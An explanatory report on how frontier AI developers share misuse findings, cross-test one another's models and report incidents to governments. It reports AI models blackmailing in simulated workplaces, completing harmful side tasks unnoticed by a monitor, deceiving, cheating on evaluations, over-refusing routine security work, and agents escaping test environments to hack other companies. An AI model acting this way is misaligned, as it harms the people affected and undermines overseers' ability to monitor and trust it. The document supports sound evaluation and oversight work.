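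In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns. Five concern finding and stopping attacks: threat detection, monitoring systems, safeguards, vulnerability assessments of its own systems, and incident response plans. The other four are safe model development, model evaluations, safety research and internal safety guidance. The list doesn't mention banning a user or passing a finding to the police, although better threat detection would naturally lead to bans.

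The limits on commercial use are not entirely clear. Under "safe model development", a company may generate training data from shared findings to fix known safety gaps. For example, it could train a model to better distinguish dangerous chemistry questions from harmless ones, which would also make the model a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests about biology or cybersecurity that could serve good or bad ends. In May, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. It was also working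 to include other frontier developers and exploring how to share information with governments.

### What outsiders can't check

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications about the agreement: the announcement, the progress update and the May brief. None of them states how many findings members have shared or how many were wrong. They also don't say what evidence a member needs before sharing a finding, whether a person must review it, or how a member withdraws a mistaken one. The agreement itself may cover all of this.

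Without a minimum standard of evidence, a sharing group can easily fill up with weak findings. The Forum warns about low-value noise, which it describes as information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance. If the other five members each sent a company 200 unreviewed findings a week, and each finding took half an hour to assess, the company would need more than twelve full-time staff to assess them.

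Independent ratings don't yet show how well companies share misuse findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are modelled on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

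The governance score covers transparency, audits, board oversight and other topics, and its median was 20%. These scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect how much a company shares with its competitors. A useful rating of information sharing would measure how many findings a company sent, what proportion recipients could confirm, and how long each took to arrive.

### Sharing evidence of distillation

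In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, which is training a model on outputs obtained from a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. According to the Hindustan Times' version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the companies wanted to detect the practice, identify who was responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

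Sharing distillation findings can serve safety, because a distilled model may learn the original's skills without its safeguards. Money is also at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Protecting revenue isn't among the Forum's nine permitted uses, so a member should be able to explain how a distillation finding relates to safety or security.

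The companies haven't published the indicators they exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes five common methods and warns that each also has harmless uses. The innocent users in this table are illustrative.

| Method | What the developer may see | Who else might do this |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a model's reasoning | Many hard science questions that ask for full working | A company writing a maths course |
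| Asking for critiques of reasoning | Worked solutions submitted for correction | A tutoring service |
| Extracting grading methods | Requests to grade answers and explain every criterion | A researcher testing a model judge |
| Generating training examples | Large batches of carefully chosen prompts | A firm making test data for its software |
| Training another model to give indistinguishable answers | Large batches of prompts that another model also receives | A team comparing models before buying one |

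A single request reveals almost nothing about whether an account is distilling a model. Request volume is more informative, and AI companies point to large-scale data requests as a measure of how common distillation attempts are. But if one in 10,000 business accounts were distilling, and a rule based on volume flagged 80% of those accounts and 1% of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be distilling.

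Comparing prompts across companies could help much more. Suppose half of the distillers and one in 10,000 of the other flagged accounts use a long prompt template that also appears in a second developer's traffic. A flagged account with a matching template then has about a 98% chance of being a distiller.

However, independent researchers also send identical prompts to several companies, as FAR.AI did when it ran the same jailbreaks on four models. If 1% of the innocent flagged accounts belonged to people doing such tests, the chance would fall to about 29%. Developers should check whether a matching account belongs to a known evaluator before treating the match as evidence of distillation, or they may ban the people who test their models.

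Account indicators are little help when someone buys conversations from third parties. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive, whereas direct attacks may be simple enough to stop. The people in those conversations may be ordinary users unaware of the buyer, so banning them could punish the wrong people.

People familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what they could share under antitrust guidance. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would address this uncertainty.

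### What public threat reports add

A published report reaches developers outside the Forum, as well as governments and researchers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. It includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Anthropic hoped other developers would use the findings to spot similar patterns. A public report of this kind helped OpenAI connect Anthropic's influence case to an actor OpenAI had banned.

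Public reports are slow to appear. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the oldest cases were about nine months old when the report came out. An attacker can change accounts and servers many times in that period.

Attackers can also learn from what companies publish. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, observed that the returning Russian operation used AI-generated images far less after Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. The operation may have been hiding a known sign of AI use. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its text after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing.

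Outsiders can correct a public report. OpenAI first rated the Russian operation's reach partly on its apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without permission, and OpenAI revised its rating. If the original finding had circulated only among a few companies, those researchers couldn't have corrected it.

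It makes sense to send other developers the accounts, servers and prompts still in use privately, and to publish the methods and the reasoning once the investigation is over.

### SAFE and a national sharing centre

In August 2026, a group of technology organisations called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a second channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near-misses, notify affected organisations and look for recurring failures. It could then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance that anyone can use. The proposal calls for neutral governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

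Under the proposed deadlines, Cybersecurity Dive reported, a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal, security and investigative constraints. The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Hugging Face was one of the victims of the OpenAI models.

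SAFE mainly covers failures of AI systems rather than findings about people who misuse them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near-misses would be the most valuable reports. When an AI agent tries to get past a boundary and fails, there is usually no breach to publicise or software flaw to patch, so other organisations never hear about it.

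The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. The comparison fits when a company reports its own agent's near-miss. In a misuse finding, the company accuses someone else, and confidentiality may prevent that person from learning about the accusation or correcting it. If SAFE accepted misuse findings, it would need stricter rules for them.

SAFE's influence will also depend on who joins. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the proposal. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

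Other researchers want an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, like the bodies through which banks, energy companies and hospitals exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects. Gekker and colleagues say the Forum provides some coordination but has gaps in participation, depth on security and day-to-day operational sharing.

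Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a centre under the US Department of Homeland Security. Its members would be data centre operators, agencies such as the NSA and FBI, and the main frontier developers, including xAI, which isn't in the Forum's group of six. Companies would report incidents and new attack methods. The agencies would send back warnings and help identify the attackers, which the companies often can't do alone.

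The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for a sharing centre. Banerjee and Aarne read the proposal as covering only critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, and want the centre to include the companies that build AI as well. Bloomberg, however, described the planned centre as partly a way for AI companies to share information about distillation.

Government agencies would contribute useful intelligence, particularly about state-sponsored hackers. But if the FBI could read everything in the exchange, a developer that warned a competitor about a user would also be reporting that user to the FBI, perhaps on much weaker evidence than it would require before deliberately making such a report. A national centre should therefore let the sender choose whether a finding about an individual goes to other developers, to the government or to both.

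### What a complete record contains

A recipient needs enough information to judge a finding without taking the sender's word for it. The following invented example shows what the developer in the virus case might send to the company whose model the user turned to.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One user asked for help making an animal virus spread more easily between mammals, and took refused requests to your model. Payment details link the account to eleven others behind one reseller. We make no claim that the user intends harm. |
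| Evidence | Dates and summaries of four refused requests, without laboratory details; the user's messages mentioning your model; encoded email addresses and payment identifiers for the twelve accounts |
| Evidence against | The plan has a plausible vaccine purpose, and most requests were routine |
| Tool and version | Biology classifier 4.2; account summariser 2.0 |
| Threshold | Cut-off 0.90; highest score 0.93. Scores are not probabilities |
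| Measured precision | Flags: 84 of 300 random flags were harmful, or 28% (95% interval 23% to 33%). Confirmed findings: a second team upheld 36 of 40, or 90% (76% to 97%). Both samples from October 2026 |
| Review | One investigator read 46 of 212 exchanges (list attached). A virologist assessed the plan before hearing her conclusion. A second investigator checked the account links |
| Confidence | Account links: high. Use of your model: moderate. Purpose of the work: low |
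| Permitted uses | Search your records, investigate and improve detection. Do not ban automatically. Ask us before passing this on |
| Handling label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Expiry date | Account details: 90 days. Description of the method: six months |
| Origin and contact | Our own investigation, not yet confirmed by anyone else. Case number and the investigator's secure address, for questions and corrections |

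The record gives a precision of 28% for flags that nobody has reviewed, which is why the developer investigated before sharing. It gives 90% for findings that an investigator has confirmed, like this one, but that figure measures only how often a second team at the same company agreed.

Rating each part of a finding separately keeps strong evidence for one part from making the others seem better supported than they are. The payment records are good evidence that the twelve accounts belong together, but they don't show what anyone planned to do with a virus. A recipient who saw only a single rating of "high" might assume that the developer was also sure about the user's purpose.

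Encoding the email addresses lets the recipient look for matches without receiving a readable list. This protects the addresses only partly, because anyone who knows the encoding method can test addresses they already have, so the company should still restrict who can see the list.

The expiry dates reflect how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. Attackers abandon accounts and servers, and an internet address may later pass to someone else. Evidence about techniques usually stays useful longer, but Gekker and colleagues warn that even a model vulnerability can become irrelevant within months.

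For a jailbreak, the developer would share the prompt template, the model versions it worked on and the number of successful attempts instead of account details. It could also add a severity rating. Tom's Hardware likens the Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks to CVSS, the common severity score for software flaws.

A developer couldn't write all of this by hand for every attack pattern it shares automatically. Software could fill in the tool, version, threshold and expiry date, and copy the precision figures from the most recent test. For any finding about a person, an investigator would need to write the claim, the evidence against it and the confidence ratings.

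### Handling and confidence labels

The handling label in the example comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which cybersecurity teams use to show how widely a recipient may share information.

| Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
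| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

AMBER+STRICT suits the virus report, because the other developer's investigators need the account details and its business customers don't. A description of the reseller's methods, without names or account details, might be labelled GREEN. A label alone doesn't create a legal duty. It also limits only who receives the information, not what they do with it, so the record needs a list of permitted uses as well.

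Confidence labels are harder to interpret. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described one scam operation as "likely" located in Cambodia, another as "very likely" in Nigeria and a third as "highly likely" in Myanmar. Unless the company defines these terms, readers can only guess how much they differ. US intelligence analysts have a standard scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. AI developers could adopt the same ranges.

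Analysts separate the probability of a claim from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An investigator who has read a user's whole history might give a 30% chance of harmful intent with high confidence. If she had read only one alarming message, she might give 50% with low confidence. A developer who receives either finding could reasonably look into it, but new evidence is more likely to change the second estimate.

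Cybersecurity companies already exchange much of this information in a machine-readable format called STIX, usually over a protocol called TAXII. STIX has fields for a handling label, an expiry date and a confidence value from 0 to 100, and senders can mark a record as revoked. Gekker and colleagues recommend extending such standards to cover attacks on AI models, since many security teams already have software that reads these standards.

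Using the format carelessly could mislead recipients. If a developer's software copied a classifier score of 0.93 into the confidence field as 93, another company might read it as a 93% chance of harm.

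## Testing a competitor's model and sharing the results

Developers can exchange model assessments as well as misuse findings. A company that tests a competitor's model may find problems that the model's developer never thought to look for, but it may also gain customers if the results look bad, so the two companies need to agree on rules before testing starts.

### From agreement to publication

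1. Agree on scope and access. The companies decide which behaviours to test, whether the testers may read the model's private reasoning, how long they may keep the data and who will see the results.
2. Fix the model version and the safeguards. Developers update their models often, so the testers record the exact version, its settings and any filters the developer has switched off.
3. Run each test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.
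4. Grade the transcripts, usually with a model judge whose error rates the testers have measured on both companies' models.
5. Read a random sample of transcripts by hand, including some that the judge passed.
6. Send the other company the results and transcripts, and give it time to reply. Its engineers may notice, for example, that the testers set up a tool wrongly.
7. Publish the results or keep some of them confidential. A prompt that reliably produces weapons instructions should go only to the developer, but the public can safely know how often the model gave such instructions.

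The testers should choose their main measures before they start. Otherwise, a company could run twenty tests and publish only the three that its competitor failed.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI exercise of 2025

On August 27, 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released the first public results from testing a competitor's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

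Both companies tested public models through an API, the interface that lets software send requests directly to a model. Each relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, without the extra instructions and safety filters that ChatGPT added.

| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 1,250 long simulated conversations | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse most readily; o3 often did as well as the Claude models or better |
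| Anthropic | 50 open-ended searches per model for harmful behaviour | OpenAI's models were somewhat easier to misuse, and o3 was no better than the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Fictional workplaces where the model could blackmail someone | In a modified version, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% |
| Anthropic | Completing a harmful side task unnoticed by a monitor | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they handled the tools better |
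| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones |
| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least, with almost no difference between the companies |

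In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user and simulated the surroundings, including tools and files. It started from 250 short descriptions of situations to explore. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations without being told which model it was grading, although a few models identified themselves.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with simulated requests for drug recipes, spyware and attacks on sporting events, often after one direct request. The auditor had given them instructions that encouraged this, which a business using the API could also do. o3 resisted misuse better but refused harmless work, such as routine security engineering, in about 4% of these deliberately extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

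Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on which situations the auditor explored. The ranking also depended on the method, since o3 did well in the long conversations but had no advantage when a different Claude model made many short attempts to draw out harmful answers. If Anthropic had published only one of these tests, readers would have been too confident in its result for o3.

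### Where the automatic graders went wrong

OpenAI disguised its forbidden questions, for example by translating them or asking how people did something "in the past". An automatic grader scored the answers. OpenAI staff read a large selection of apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

In one example, a landlord wanted a professional way to turn away families, old people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful screening criteria and told the landlord to apply them uniformly, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes on every model, but more often on the Claude models.

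The main measure covered only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a grader's mistakes can greatly distort the score. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 attempts safely, but the grader wrongly marks 60 as completely harmful. Those 60 make up half of the worst 120, so the model scores 0.5 instead of 1, even though the grader was right 95% of the time.

OpenAI's correction is more believable because it favoured a competitor, but a fair correction also needs a sample of the answers that the grader passed.

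In scenarios about deception and self-preservation, Anthropic's judge model often failed to track the consequences of the tested model's actions, and the highest-scoring transcripts were more convoluted than alarming. Bowman and colleagues rightly published no scores for these behaviours.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better. In most of the tests, Anthropic's software passed tool requests as plain text, in a format its staff had optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of all transcripts, usually by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. The software also discarded the models' reasoning between turns, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools didn't support that model well.

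Testing models through an identical interface can also be unfair. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate set of instructions that ranks above the user's. Claude had no equivalent, so in a test where users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away answers, OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. This removed a protection that OpenAI's customers could have used. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

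The software around a model still makes a big difference to its score. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on this reasoning benchmark with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with a neutral version. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a gap that size could determine whether a model is judged to need stronger safeguards.

Companies also tend to design tests around the weaknesses of the models they know best. OpenAI tested Claude partly by replaying conversations that its red-teamers had written while attacking OpenAI's own models. It developed most of its deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems.

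Suppose two models each fail 10% of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If one developer builds a test from the 100 prompts its own model failed, that model will fail nearly all of them, while the competitor's will fail about ten and look far safer, although the two are equally weak. For this reason, Claude's lead over o3 on the replayed conversations is poor evidence that Claude was more robust, as OpenAI acknowledged.

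A tester that wants to embarrass a competitor can search for prompts that only the competitor's model fails. Two companies could also test each other's models leniently, hoping for the same in return. Neither seems to have happened in 2025, since Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. But readers had to rely on the excerpts the companies chose, and Anthropic's judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured other Claude models.

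| Problem | Most useful check | What it won't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interface | The other developer reads the full transcripts and reruns failures with its own software | Which software a real user would choose |
| Tests tuned on one company's models | Each company supplies half the prompts, and a third party adds new ones | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |
| Chance differences between runs | Repeat runs, with a separate count for each scenario | Whether the scenarios are realistic |
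| Interest in the outcome | A third party reruns a random sample and grades it with an unrelated judge | Whether the third party has interests of its own |

Sharing transcripts takes the least work of these checks and would also have exposed the grading errors. Repeat runs are especially important for rare behaviour. If o3's 9% blackmail rate came from 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 16%.

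An average over scenarios needs more careful interpretation, because a model that always deceives in one of 13 scenarios and never in the others has the same average as a model that deceives 7.7% of the time in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also reported how many scenarios had rates of zero, below 5% and below 50%.

### What has followed since 2025

The models from the exercise are now several generations old. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports came out, and its current models include GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's include Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The 2025 scores don't show how the current models behave.

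OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* places the talks before the summer's security incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) gives the reported terms as a legally binding agreement, API access to each other's commercial models and a promise not to keep the data.

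Rai said the negotiations were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a summary of other coverage, but neither company has published results from a second exercise.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester with access to a model could use its outputs for distillation, and a written warning from a competitor could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Elon Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

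A ban on keeping data would reduce the distillation risk but prevent the tester from rechecking a disputed result. The tested company or a third party could store the transcripts instead.

In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation.

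The planned organisation would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

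These reports describe cooperation on standards, and none says that the three companies are testing each other's models. Common standards could still make such tests easier. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that standardised test software would help, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would meet regularly to set safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

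Third parties also compare current models directly. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between Gemini and the others is too large to be chance, provided the set-up was fair to each model. The gap between GPT and Claude may be due to chance. If 0.8% meant one failure in 125 runs, the confidence interval would extend to 4.4%.

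Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has developed tests with Nvidia, though Nvidia's open models had some of the worst results.

### Joint testing by governments

Before the companies' 2025 exercise, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (the British one is now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says that the institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release. OpenAI could therefore still have changed the model or its safeguards, or delayed the release. The 2025 exercise covered models already on the market.

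The institutes ran separate tests of the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts from agencies including the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health helped the American team. In the question-answering tests, another model usually graded the responses, and a person who knew the correct answers then checked the grades.

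The version of o1 the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better, and made no claims about other versions. A developer that gives testers an early version should say what changed between that version and the release, and let them rerun the tests that the changes could affect.

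Running separate tests was useful because the results differed. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45% and the best other model solved 35%. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%. With only one of these results, OpenAI could have misjudged whether o1 was more dangerous than existing models. The gap in the American test was only four challenges, and NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

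The institutes don't sell competing models, and they can draw on classified expertise that a company may lack. But they depended on OpenAI for access and had little time. The British institute also chose not to publish its biology results. That may be sensible where details could help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the two countries' findings.

### A right to reply without a right to edit

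The tested company should be able to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details or trade secrets, but not to change the conclusions. Deciding which trade secrets to remove is hard, because information about how a model works may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its risk.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, ran into this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters' reporting, says the investigation took six days instead of the planned two. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps.

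OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. However, they acknowledged that when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators in future. An evaluator can soften a report for this reason even if the developer never asks it to.

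In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says that evaluators control their conclusions and what they publish if it has worked with them before, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it doesn't seek the right to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

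Giving a developer the right to approve a new evaluator's reports is hard to defend, since readers have the least reason to trust an evaluator with no track record. It would be better for the evaluator to give the developer a fixed period to reply, print its objections beside the findings and mark each redaction. If they disagree about a redaction, a third party bound to secrecy could read the full text and state whether the missing part changes the conclusion.

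### Who may talk to the evaluator

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. In September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had passed information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story. Greenblatt denies being the source. METR had contracted him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, and has since hired him.

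OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says the investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

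The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

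Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

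The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the accounts may be partly compatible. Korbak could have had full authority to talk to METR and still have used a channel that OpenAI didn't allow. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, analysed logs for METR and had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that show less of a model's reasoning. These roles made it harder to see what employees could discuss with him. For example, an employee could be free to discuss a log with him but not the design of the model that produced it.

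Permission to work with an evaluator is therefore too vague. Before a joint test begins, the developer should list in writing who on each side may exchange findings, what they may share and which channels they may use. It should also name someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

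Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. That gives staff a clear default, but a new architecture may be what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR should at least know when the company has withheld something because it falls into one of these categories, so that the evaluator can limit its conclusions.

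Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators will get less help from the people best placed to tell them that a log is incomplete or a test is unrealistic.

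## Reporting findings to governments and outside auditors

Developers must report some findings to governments, though they can usually choose whether to warn a competitor. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting rules for companies that build the most powerful models.

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define in nearly the same words. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), there are four kinds:

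- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law reserves this term for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
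- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Harm that the AI system causes indirectly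 also counts.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. The code's requirements in the table come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The state entries come from Counsel Stack's copy of California's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

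| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
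| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
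| Required content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, available evidence and response; later, the root cause |

All three states also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

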